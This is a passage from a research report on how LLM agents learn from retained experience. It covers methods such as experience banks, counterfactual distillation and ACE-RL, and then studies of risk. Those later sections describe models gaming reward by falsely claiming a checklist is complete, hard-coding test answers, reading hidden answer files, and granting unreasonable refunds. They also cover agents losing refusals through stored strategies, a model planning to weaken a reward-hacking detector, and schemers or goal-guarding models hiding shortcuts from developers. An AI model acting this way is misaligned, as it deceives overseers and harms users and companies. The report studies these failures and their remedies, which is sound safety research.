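| Original model | 27 | 16 | 20 |
| Experience bank | 28 | 19 | 21 |
| Fine-tuning and experience bank | 35 | 13 | 19 |

He and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suits applications where a function call can often complete the task, while the bank suits those that need more clicking and typing. On Calc, a spreadsheet program, fine-tuning reduced the share of actions that were function calls from 61.5% to 47.8%. The researchers suggest that Claude's demonstrations led the smaller model away from a strategy that had worked for it.

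The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The bank's gains were one, three and one tasks. According to the published algorithm, the agent learned from demonstrations of the same seed tasks it was evaluated on, so some of the Chrome gain could come from memorizing solutions. In addition, Claude judged whether the agent had succeeded.

The experiment didn't test fine-tuning alone, so it can't show what the agent would lose if the bank were removed after fine-tuning. That test would also show whether the bank contributed to the gain on Chrome or the losses elsewhere.

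### Training the action without the lesson

Counterfactual Distillation transfers what an agent learns from reflection into the weights, so that the agent needs no store later:

1. The agent attempts a task. At regular intervals, or after a failure, it picks out a bad decision and writes a lesson about it.
2. The program resets the environment and replays the earlier actions up to that decision.
3. With the lesson in its context, the agent chooses again and continues from there. It can reflect on the new attempt too, so the attempts form a branching tree.
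4. Training removes the lesson from the input and makes the revised action more likely.

The loss for the last step is

L = −E[log π(a′ | h, q)],

where q is the task, h is the history before the decision and a′ is the revised action. The agent chose a′ with the lesson in its context, but the trained model has to predict it without the lesson. A second loss term rehearses actions from successful attempts.

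Ge and colleagues applied the method to models already trained with GRPO, and compared it with giving those models an ACE playbook. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. In each cell, the first number is the success rate for one attempt, and the second is the share of tasks solved at least once in 128 independent attempts.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO and playbook | GRPO and Counterfactual Distillation |
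|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 67.5 / 85.4 | 68.7 / 86.8 | 66.5 / 89.2 |
| ALFWorld | 69.5 / 91.4 | 66.3 / 89.6 | 67.5 / 94.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 27.2 / 57.3 | 28.5 / 50.0 | 27.9 / 62.0 |
| Sokoban | 58.2 / 68.0 | 61.3 / 70.8 | 64.6 / 78.4 |

Distillation clearly increased the range of tasks the model could sometimes solve. On a single attempt, though, it beat GRPO on only two of the four benchmarks and did worse than the playbook on WebShop and ScienceWorld. The playbook reduced the number of ScienceWorld tasks solved within 128 attempts, perhaps because reading the same advice every time makes attempts more alike.

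Part of distillation's advantage came from the additional training. On ScienceWorld, rehearsing successes without the revised actions raised the 128-attempt score from 57.3% to 59.3%, and adding the revised actions raised it to 62.0%. With longer training, GRPO reached single-attempt success rates of 71.2% on WebShop and 70.7% on Sokoban, above distillation's results in the table. Alternating GRPO and distillation gave the highest rates, 74.3% and 78.7%, but this schedule included extra rounds of data collection and training, so the comparison is not equal.

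Ge and colleagues also trained a version that kept the lessons in its training input. On Sokoban, it solved 72.0% of tasks within 128 attempts, compared with 78.4% for the version trained without them. On WebShop, it reached 84.8%, slightly worse than GRPO alone, while the version trained without lessons in its input reached 89.2%. A model that always trains with a lesson in its input can learn to follow the lesson without learning to act correctly on its own.

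The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a puzzle but may be impossible on a live website. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Training with and without retrieved lessons

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, keep the store but train the model to work without it too. After each episode, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded and writes a lesson. The estimate, φ, produces an extra reward for progress:

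R = max(0, φ − Φ)

Φ is the highest average success rate of any earlier group of attempts at the same task. Suppose Φ is 0.25, and a failed shopping attempt that found the right product but chose the wrong colour has an estimated completion of 0.6. That attempt gets a reward of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Once the agent's success rate on this task has reached 75%, Φ is 0.75 and the same attempt gets no reward.

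The lessons go into a memory. The agent retrieves lessons that come from similar tasks and have preceded successes, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. During training, only half of the attempts at each task receive lessons.

One version also trains the agent's reflections. It rewards them for correctly predicting whether the attempt succeeded, not for how much the lesson helps later. The formula multiplies this reward by the task reward, so if a failed attempt earns zero, the agent gets no reward for recognizing the failure.

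With Qwen2.5-7B, this version succeeded on 82.3% of WebShop tasks on the first attempt, compared with 66.9% for GRPO. It also scored higher than GRPO on ALFWorld (95.6% vs. 77.3%), Sokoban (38.3% vs. 11.2%) and MineSweeper (48.2% vs. 39.3%).

When Zhang, Liu and colleagues then switched off the memory on WebShop, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 77.1%. In the version without trained reflections, it fell from 78.9% to 76.8%. Within three attempts, both versions still solved about as many tasks as before. The team concludes that the weights had largely absorbed the feedback.

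This conclusion may be too strong. Half of the 15.4-point gain over GRPO did not come from reflection, because discounting rewards within an episode was enough to raise GRPO from 66.9% to 74.7%. The agent without its memory scored only 2.4 points above that discounted baseline, which is within the variation between runs. By this comparison, most of the benefit of reflection on WebShop disappeared when the memory was removed.

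STRIDE's smaller model scored almost 20 points lower on ALFWorld without its stored strategies, which had always been in its context during training. RetroAgent lost less without its lessons, possibly because half of its training attempts were made without them, though the tasks and models also differ.

### Training a model to write its own playbook

Experience-handoff reinforcement learning trains a model to write a useful store as well as to use one. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, ACE-RL, a single model fills the three roles of ACE and is trained in all of them. For each task, a training step works as follows:

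1. The model makes four attempts with the current playbook.
2. It writes two reflections on one of these attempts, chosen at random.
3. It proposes three playbook edits based on one reflection and one edit based on the other.
4. The program applies each valid edit to a copy of the playbook and tests the copy with one new attempt.

Each edit receives the reward of the attempt that used it, and each reflection receives the average reward of its edits. Training compares edits from the same reflection with each other, and compares reflections on the same attempt with each other. A good reflection on a failed attempt can therefore receive a positive advantage.

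The program decides separately which playbook to keep. It adopts the best new version only if that version scores at least as high as the attempt the model reflected on. Suppose that attempt scored 0.7, and three edits from one reflection led to scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the fourth edit also falls short of 0.7, the old playbook stays. But the third edit still scored above its group's average, so training makes similar edits more likely. Each edit is tested only once, so luck affects both which playbook the program keeps and which edits training encourages.

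The program also empties each task's playbook before every third encounter with the task, because tips from an early, weak version of the model could mislead later versions.

Kim and colleagues compared this method with GRPO at about equal training compute, not counting the cost of generating text. They used Qwen3-0.6B for Mastermind and MBPP, and Qwen3-4B for AppWorld and MiniSWEBench, a set of real software issues. The table shows the average best reward in three attempts, out of 100:

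| Benchmark | GRPO, no playbook | GRPO with playbook | ACE-RL with playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind | 68.6 | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| MBPP | 86.7 | 82.0 | 98.7 |
| AppWorld | 62.5 | 59.7 | 66.7 |
| MiniSWEBench | 24.5 | 26.0 | 34.0 |

Giving the GRPO model a playbook lowered its score on two benchmarks, so training a model to act doesn't necessarily teach it to write useful notes. ACE-RL had the highest score on all four benchmarks, but its lead on AppWorld is about the size of the standard error, and the team trained each method only once. The MBPP score may also overstate the model's programming ability, since some of its solutions hard-coded the answers to the tests it had seen.

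To measure the playbook's contribution, Kim and colleagues ran the trained model again and discarded all its edits to the playbook. On MBPP, the score fell only from 98.7 to 97.7, so nearly all the gain over GRPO was in the weights. On MiniSWEBench, it fell by 9 points to 25.0, close to the score of GRPO without a playbook, so training had improved the model there mainly by teaching it to write and use notes. On Mastermind, the playbook helped on the second and third attempts, but from the fifth attempt onwards the model did slightly better without it.

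## Reward hacking and safety drift through retained experience

An agent that keeps whatever raised its score can also learn reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that the task's designer did not intend. For example, some of the ACE-RL model's programs hard-coded the answers to tests it had seen. Retained experience can also cause what researchers call safety drift, where an agent becomes less likely to refuse harmful or unreasonable requests, even when that experience comes entirely from ordinary work.

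### How a loop keeps a shortcut

Suppose honest attempts at a task always fail, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a shortcut that earns full marks. An agent without memory uses the shortcut in 1% of its attempts, no matter how many it makes. An agent that stores its successes has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of finding the shortcut within ten attempts and a 63% chance within 100, and once it has found the shortcut, it can use it every time. Reflection can speed this up, because a low score for an honest attempt prompts the agent to look for another approach. An agent's behavior on its first attempt is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior on its tenth, even if the agent has no incentive to influence later episodes.

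Many of these methods check a change before keeping it, but the checks don't prevent this. GEPA and ACE-RL compare scores, and a shortcut scores well. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that a locally successful update has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". A lesson can be harmless where the agent learned it and unsafe elsewhere. For example, an instant refund may be right for a customer whose parcel was lost, but not for everyone who complains.

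### A checklist that honest answers can't pass

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) demonstrated the effect in four OpenAI models that are now long outdated. In its main task, a user asks the model to confirm that every item on a checklist was complete before an expensive training run began. The model had not finished some of the items assigned to it, and it is too late to do them. Claiming that the list is complete earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −1. After each failure, the model sees its reward, writes a reflection much as in Reflexion, and tries again with its earlier attempts in context. The trial ends once it succeeds.

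GPT-4o mini never gamed the task in 10,240 single attempts, while GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of 1,024 and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. With several attempts and reflection, GPT-4o mini gamed the task in 2% of 512 trials, and the rate for the other models, which included o1-preview, reached 97%. Retrying alone can't explain such a high rate, because ten independent attempts at o1-mini's single-attempt rate would have produced at least one false claim in only about 10% of trials.

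However, only gaming could earn a high reward in this task, so the experiment measured whether a model eventually games the reward when honest attempts always fail, not how often it would choose a shortcut over an honest solution. The requested answer was also either true or false, so a low score for one pointed directly to the other. McKee-Reid and colleagues show a transcript in which a model plans to lie and then does so, but they note that the reasoning is often less coherent. Sometimes the model tries to complete the missing items instead.

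The o1 models had only 32 trials each, so one trial changes their rates by about three percentage points. The multi-attempt condition added memory, visible rewards and reflection together, so the contribution of each is unclear. In a more extreme task, the model could score well only by rewriting its own reward function. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never did this without fine-tuning.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then used such trials to produce training data. GPT-4o mini worked through four tasks, the first of which involved agreeing with a user's philosophical views and the last of which was the checklist. After each task, they fine-tuned the model on its high-reward attempts. Three of the six training runs used data from single attempts, and the other three used data from trials of up to five attempts, with the same budget of output tokens. They then tested the fine-tuned models on the reward-function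 task in single attempts without reflection.

In two of the three runs with multi-attempt data, the model rewrote its reward function, though very rarely. It never did so in the runs with single-attempt data. The comparison is weak because only one single-attempt run produced enough examples to complete all four training tasks, compared with two multi-attempt runs. But it suggests that training can put a shortcut found in context into the weights, and clearing the store would not remove it from there.

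### Newer models

Newer models may not have near-zero rates of reward hacking on a first attempt. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models gamed simple gridworld tasks without task-specific training. *COBALT* (2026) finds that recent models still game faulty test results when they revise code within one context, and that training on deliberately perturbed data only partly corrects this.

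*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a repeat on current models. It adds a mock file system with planted shortcuts to a collection of text games, so that a program can detect every use of a shortcut. In one experiment, agents played Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the answer in a hidden file. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games, with access to all the earlier games in a series. They often played several games before first using the file, but after that they almost always used it again. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never used it.

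Without memory, a hack in one game shouldn't make the same model more likely to hack in the next, so this pattern suggests that the retained record matters. The pattern doesn't show whether the record increased the agent's tendency to cheat or only gave it the location of the answer. A run with the memory erased between games would measure the record's total effect. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling a fresh agent where the file is.

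Unlike the checklist task, these games can be won honestly. Across games with a hidden answer, 12 models won an average of 61% of the games in which they did not cheat. Cheating also varied with the kind of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer, but it exploited planted bugs in 28% of its series. In separate single-game tests, explicitly forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

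### Fewer refusals and more refunds

Safety drift can occur even when the agent takes no shortcut in the original task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on real software issues for three rounds and summarize its strategies. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without these strategies in its context. The strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised its rate of successful harmful responses from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor successfully carried out about a quarter of the requests.

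Shao and colleagues suggest that the agent relied too heavily on past experience. Alternatively, any long text about completing coding tasks may make a model more compliant, whatever lessons the text contains. A control with irrelevant text of the same length, like the one Jia and Li used for driving agents, would help distinguish these explanations.

In another experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored their ratings. Every ten rounds, the team tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs from rounds 50 to 60 include an unreasonable refund that received a high rating, after which the agent associated refunds with good ratings. This is reward hacking through ordinary experience, since the agent learned to please the rater at the company's expense.

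To compare more models, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions with their ratings, followed by a new query. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven models responded unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average when given the histories, and in none without them. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the cases test how a model uses biased experience, not how often it would accumulate such experience on its own.

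*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models on the same kind of cases. The table shows the average rate of unsafe responses, calculated from the paper's results for each model. In the last column, the prompt also included a warning about the stored experience.

| Field | No memory (%) | With memory (%) | Memory and warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
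| Sales | 48.2 | 80.9 | 53.6 |
| Service | 0.9 | 89.1 | 80.0 |
| Medicine | 0.0 | 63.6 | 55.5 |
| Finance | 0.9 | 31.8 | 23.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition, so the effect does not occur in every model. GPT-5.2's unsafe response rate reached 100% in both sales and service but stayed at zero in finance. The second study extends the result to newer models, but it is not an independent replication because it shares several researchers with the first. It also found many unsafe sales responses without memory, whereas the first found none. With only ten cases per field, differences between individual models are uncertain.

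Stored tools and workflows can cause similar problems. Shao and colleagues had agents create a tool for a harmless task and then gave them a similar task with a security risk. Across 25 cases, eight models acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Some tools contained a vulnerability, while others were sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using them. In a separate test, an automatic search for a better coding workflow lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selected workflow generated three answers and combined them, which tended to favour the most detailed answer even when it was the most harmful.

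### Biased feedback over several rounds

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such problems grow as an agent adds its own responses to its memory. The memory initially contained both correct and misleading entries, so the high initial rates of unsafe behaviour reflect planted errors. The comparison of runs with and without user feedback is closer to how experience ordinarily accumulates in memory. In the runs with feedback, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution.

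Nine models gave unsafe answers to an average of 76.2% of 108 advice questions in the first round, both with and without feedback. By the third round, the average was 75.2% without feedback and 85.5% with it. The increase came from feedback that rewarded the wrong responses, since storing more responses did not by itself make the agents less safe on average.

A second set of 83 tasks required agents to use tools. Unsafe behaviour increased over the rounds even without feedback, but memory was not clearly the cause. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate rose from 77.1% to 89.2% with memory and from 78.3% to 89.2% without it. The later queries were therefore probably harder to handle safely, and the increase would have looked like safety drift without the no-memory control.

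### Warnings, corrections and checks before storage

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are only for reference and that it must decide independently. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, this instruction raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss. It also reduced unsafe responses in their 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Liu and colleagues' warning had a smaller effect on average, and it made two models worse in sales.

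Xie and colleagues compared a safety prompt with a tool that lets the agent correct misleading entries in its memory. The figures below are average rates of unsafe answers to the advice questions in the third round.

| Remedy | No feedback (%) | Biased feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 85.5 |
| Safety prompt | 54.5 | 69.6 |
| Safety prompt and correction tool | 35.4 | 49.9 |

The correction tool helped most, but the agents also had a web search tool on these questions, which may account for part of the gain. Most models became less accurate at identifying misleading entries over the three rounds. The correction tool was also much less effective on tasks that required other tools.

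Checking lessons before storing them could keep the agent from ever using a harmful one. The check has to measure something other than the score the lesson improved, because a successful shortcut would pass that test. Shao and colleagues propose scanning new tools for vulnerabilities before storage and having a second model check them again before reuse, but they did not test this. They did test a prompt that told the agent to assess the safety of outside software before adding it to its tools. On projects containing hidden malicious code, the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%. The model still accepted almost a third of these projects, and a check for malicious code wouldn't necessarily catch a bad lesson about refunds.

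Another option is to store examples of appropriate refusals alongside the successes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that this reduced the loss of safety but made agents refuse too many harmless requests, according to *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Records of origin and periodic resets

A record of each entry's origin would help a developer find the later lessons that built on a bad one. It could list the episode and feedback that produced the entry, and the older entries that were in the context at the time. In the refund case, a developer could use this record to trace the problem back to the one conversation that started it and find every lesson that conversation influenced. Chen and colleagues include origin among the properties that a safe store should preserve, but they say there is little evidence on repairing later lessons.

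A periodic reset, like the one in ACE-RL, removes bad lessons without having to identify them, but it also removes useful ones. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which is about small models that repeat failed tool calls, notes that clearing the context before a retry removes the diagnosis of the failure along with the harmful content.

In the checklist experiment, gaming emerged within a few attempts, so a reset every 50 episodes would have come too late to prevent it. Resets also don't change the feedback, so if customers keep giving high ratings for unreasonable refunds, the agent can learn to grant them again.

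### Outside supervision

ANCHOR adds a separate language model as a supervisor. Shi and colleagues tested it on two systems that train their own weights, Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) and R-Zero. In both, one part invents tasks, another solves them, and a program checks the answers. The supervisor reviews the tasks, plans, reasoning, outputs and results. It points out problems without supplying solutions, and a summary of its comments goes into the prompt for later steps.

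One test used Shao and colleagues' benchmark of misleading histories. The table shows how often four of the six models resisted the shortcut. The control was a fixed prompt with similar safety rules but no supervisor feedback.

| System and base model | Before self-training (%) | Self-training alone (%) | With fixed prompt (%) | With ANCHOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 29.3 | 39.0 | 53.7 |
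| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 73.2 |
| AZR, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| AZR, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.7 |

Supervision helped R-Zero substantially. The published scores are consistent with a test of 41 items, so the larger R-Zero model resisted about 12 more shortcuts with ANCHOR than with the fixed prompt. For all four AZR models, the difference was only one or two items. The supervisor's instructions are close to what the test measures, since they list unnecessary freebies as a warning sign and use a refund as an example. Testing unfamiliar kinds of shortcut would show how far the benefit extends.

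Feedback on the results of running the code mattered most. Removing it lowered performance by 14.3% on average across five measures of coding, mathematics and safety, compared with 1.7% to 6.2% for the other kinds of review. Shi and colleagues also found that reviewing 30% to 40% of the material gave most of the benefit. These experiments changed the model's weights, so they don't show how well a supervisor would protect an agent that learns only through retained text.

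### Testing after many attempts

A developer who tests only first attempts can miss these problems. GPT-4o mini never gamed the checklist in 10,240 single attempts, which puts its true rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But it gamed the checklist in 2% of trials with several attempts.

If a behavior occurs in 2% of complete trials, a test with 32 trials would miss it about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52), and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 149 trials. The agent also needs the same kind of memory store and feedback during the test that it will have in use. The test needs a control without memory as well, because behavior may also change if later tasks are harder.

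The timing of tests matters too, since the customer service agent still looked safe at round 50. Repeating the tests at intervals can catch later changes, although an agent may do harm between tests. Chen and colleagues also recommend testing again once a repaired agent has resumed learning, because a test right after the repair can't show whether the problem will return.

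## Whether the outer loop gives the model goals beyond one episode

An agent can learn to cheat over repeated attempts while caring only about the current one. An improvement loop might also produce a model that gives up reward in the current episode to get reward in later ones. Such a model might hide a shortcut so that developers don't remove it, or behave well in tests to protect its future influence. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, partly because "episode" has two meanings.

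### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith defines the intuitive episode as the natural-seeming unit that developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update can depend on what happens after training ends.

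What people call an episode often matches the period over which training pushes the model to optimize reward, for example because the environment resets after each game. But in one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Whether training will push the agent to give depends on whether the update for today's choice responds to tomorrow's reward, even if each day is called an episode.

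LaMer credits an action with reward from later episodes of the same trial, so its incentivized episode is the whole trial of up to three games, even though its intuitive episode is one game. A model that explores in the first game to win the third is still pursuing reward within the incentivized episode. A goal about later trials, or about the world after deployment, would extend beyond the incentivized episode, and LaMer's objective does not directly reward such a goal.

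### What each kind of loop selects

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

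Suppose an agent spends part of an episode exploring a website's menus and writing a note about them. This costs it 0.3 of reward now, and the note adds 0.6 to the next episode. If the store persists, the incentive to explore is present, because the agent gains 0.3 overall. Whether the loop reveals this incentive depends on what the loop selects and how it assigns credit:

| System | What the loop selects | What it selects for | Credit for exploring |
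|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with a memory | Nothing, or entries from successful episodes | Success in the episode that produced the entry | None |
| Frozen weights, with text selected by later scores | Prompts, lessons or skills | The score of the runs that test the text | −0.3 or +0.3, depending on the test |
| Weights trained on single-episode reward, with a persistent memory | Weights | Reward in the current episode | −0.3 |
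| Weights trained on cross-episode return | Weights | Discounted reward over the trial | −0.3 + 0.6γ |

If the weights are frozen and only the memory is updated, the outer loop does not change the model's own tendencies. The model may still explore to help later attempts, because the prompt mentions them or because it learned to plan ahead during its original training. The memory means that this existing tendency can improve those attempts.

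When the loop selects text by later scores, the result depends on whether it scores episodes separately or together. GEPA tests each prompt on separate tasks, so a prompt that recommended this kind of exploration would score 0.3 lower with no later gain to offset the loss. An optimizer that scored two consecutive episodes with a shared memory would count both the loss and the later gain, and the prompt would score 0.3 higher overall. A loop can also select a note because it helped later, without rewarding the agent's decision to write it. In either case, any long-range goal would be in the text or in the way the model interprets it.

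The last two systems train the weights. With single-episode credit, the update counts only the 0.3 loss from exploring. With cross-episode credit, it also counts the later reward of 0.6, multiplied by a discount factor γ. The net value of exploring is 0.36 − 0.3 = 0.06 when γ is 0.6 and 0.24 − 0.3 = −0.06 when γ is 0.4, and exploring breaks even at γ = 0.5. Some systems mix the two kinds of credit. For example, experience-handoff reinforcement learning rewards each playbook edit according to the next attempt.

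The −0.3 for single-episode training assumes that the algorithm compares attempts that start with the same store. Suppose it instead compares an agent that always explores with one that never does, each with its own store. From the second episode on, the explorer gains 0.6 from its previous note and loses 0.3 producing the next one, so it scores 0.3 higher than the other agent. An outer loop that scores just one episode at a time can therefore still favour the explorer.

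### Tests with myopic learners

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can improve its later results by accepting a worse result now. They wanted a myopic learner, meaning one that optimizes only the current step's result, so the learner passes if it does not make this trade.

The first test is a prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that both have a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance, σ², from the next step's error. This lowers the total error over time if σ² is above 0.25.

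The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next, whatever the previous move was. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect. The test has the same structure as the website example, with the previous move in place of the stored note.

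Ordinary learners almost always passed. One was a predictor trained by gradient descent, and the other was an agent trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a discount factor of zero. When the agent's weights are fixed, its current move in this test is statistically independent of its previous one, so on average the update reflects only the immediate effect of cooperating, a loss of 0.5.

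Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT) as an outer loop. PBT trains many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Although the inner loop was still myopic, learners now often made the sacrifice in both tests, especially with large populations and short intervals.

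One cause of the cooperation is that PBT can select over a longer period than the inner loop. But agents cooperated even when the interval was a single round, so there must be another cause. Krueger and colleagues point to the correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous move. Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection, earns 0.5, and PBT copies it over another agent. In the next round, the original defector earns −0.5 because its previous move was defection, and PBT replaces it. Defection raises an agent's reward for only one round, so cooperation can persist even though PBT never adds up the rewards of two rounds.

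Two control experiments separated these causes. In the first, an outer loop trained with REINFORCE maximized the total reward of the last T rounds. Agents became non-myopic only when T was greater than one, so a longer horizon is enough by itself to make them non-myopic.

The second control used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. When such an agent switches to defection, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 for each further defection, so its estimate for defection falls until it switches back. In the failed runs, the estimates for both actions stayed at about −0.07. The agent learned to cooperate only when it started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and its previous move counted as cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to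 defect.

These results show that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour. They don't show how often the problem would occur in a language model, which is a far larger network and is usually trained with a different algorithm.

### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues used context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. In the website example, the explorer would lose 0.3 and a competitor would gain the 0.6, so an outer loop that ranked the learners would favour those that did not explore.

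Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary learners in both tests, except in some cases with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run of the Q-learning experiment, swapping prevented agents from cooperating most of the time.

It did not work in a more complex simulation, where a recommender predicted which news articles users would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones and changed how likely they were to return. The recommender could therefore raise its accuracy by making better predictions or by changing its audience. PBT improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with PBT had caused more change than equally accurate ones trained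 without it.

With PBT, context swapping had no significant effect on these changes, and without PBT it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the environment drifted apart, so a good recommendation in one could be a bad one in another. Language-model agents with separate stores could have a similar problem, since an agent given another agent's notes might lose the benefit of its own experience along with the incentive to prepare for later episodes. Most of the language-model methods in this report also train a single set of weights, so there are no competing learners to swap.

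### From selected behaviour to goals

The agent in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It can learn to cooperate, but it can't represent the next round or plan for it. Selection for later reward can therefore produce behaviour that increases later reward without giving the agent a goal of getting it.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a general account for more capable models, in which selection strengthens any computation whose effects on behaviour lead to its own selection. Several kinds of motivation fit this description. A reward-seeker wants reward for its own sake. A schemer wants influence after training to achieve some other long-term goal, and seeks reward as a way to keep that influence. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower motives and habits that together earn high reward. According to *Clarifying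 the role of the behavioral selection model*, the optimal motivations all produce the same behaviour, so high reward in training is not enough to identify which one a model has. For example, an agent that explores a website early in a trial may want the highest total reward, or it may just have a habit of opening unfamiliar menus.

One argument for expecting a goal is that it works in more situations than a habit. A habit of opening menus is useless in a spreadsheet, whereas an agent that wants reward over the whole trial can work out what to explore there. Training on varied tasks may therefore strengthen the goal. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a separate habit for each could be enough, and habits require less reasoning. Models also often never try shortcuts during training that would have increased their reward, so training doesn't necessarily produce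 the goal that would earn the most.

Long-range goals might also arise without any reward for them. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The goals "maximize coins in the next ten minutes" and "maximize coins over all time" could earn the same reward, but the second may be simpler for the model to represent because it has no time limit. Humans are a loose analogy, since some care about the very distant future even though evolution never selected them for effects on that timescale.

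An agent that learns to value later steps within an episode may also value steps that come after a reset, especially if its notes or the website persist. If this leads it to sacrifice reward in the current episode, single-episode training should shorten its planning horizon again, but only if training includes opportunities for such a sacrifice. In fully isolated episodes, the agent can't do anything for a later episode, so a preference for doing so barely reduces its reward and may survive training.

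Developers can also create an outer loop unintentionally when they compare versions of a model, change the training settings and release the version that does best. Carlsmith gives a simplified example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and only the best performer in the final game is kept. This favours an agent that sacrifices earlier games to do better in the last one. But Carlsmith notes that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Choosing one of 1,000 agents supplies at most about 10 bits of information, while the inner loop can update every agent many times before that choice.

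### How broadly a reward-seeker defines its reward

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* considers models that already want reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward-seeker cares only about reward that reinforces its current actions, while a beyond-episode reward-seeker cares about reward for a wider "self", such as every copy of the model with the same weights. Beyond-episode reward-seekers are more dangerous because their copies have a reason to cooperate and to avoid detection.

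Training text usually treats an AI model as one individual, and character training may strengthen this view. A model may therefore start reinforcement learning with a notion of itself that extends beyond one episode. The essay gives weak evidence from a model that developers had deliberately trained to reward-hack. When asked to write a prompt for detecting reward hacking, the model planned to weaken the detector, even though the detector would not judge its current episode.

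Training penalizes the wider goal when episodes affect each other. Suppose a model cheats on a task and is then rewarded in a separate episode for reporting this honestly. If it hides the cheating so that developers won't remove the shortcut, it loses that reward. A model working on shared code may also lose reward if it helps another copy at the expense of its own part. In the website example, single-episode credit also penalizes the wider goal, as long as attempts start from the same store.

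The model could respond by becoming an on-episode reward-seeker or by "goal-guarding", which means doing what training rewards now so that training won't change its goal. Goal-guarding requires the model to understand the pressures on it and plan around them. The change to on-episode reward-seeking may be small, since both motives aim at reward and differ mainly in whose reward counts. Assuming a near-future model seeks reward, the author tentatively judges the probability to be 55% for on-episode reward-seeking, 25% for beyond-episode reward-seeking with goal-guarding, and 20% for beyond-episode reward-seeking without it.

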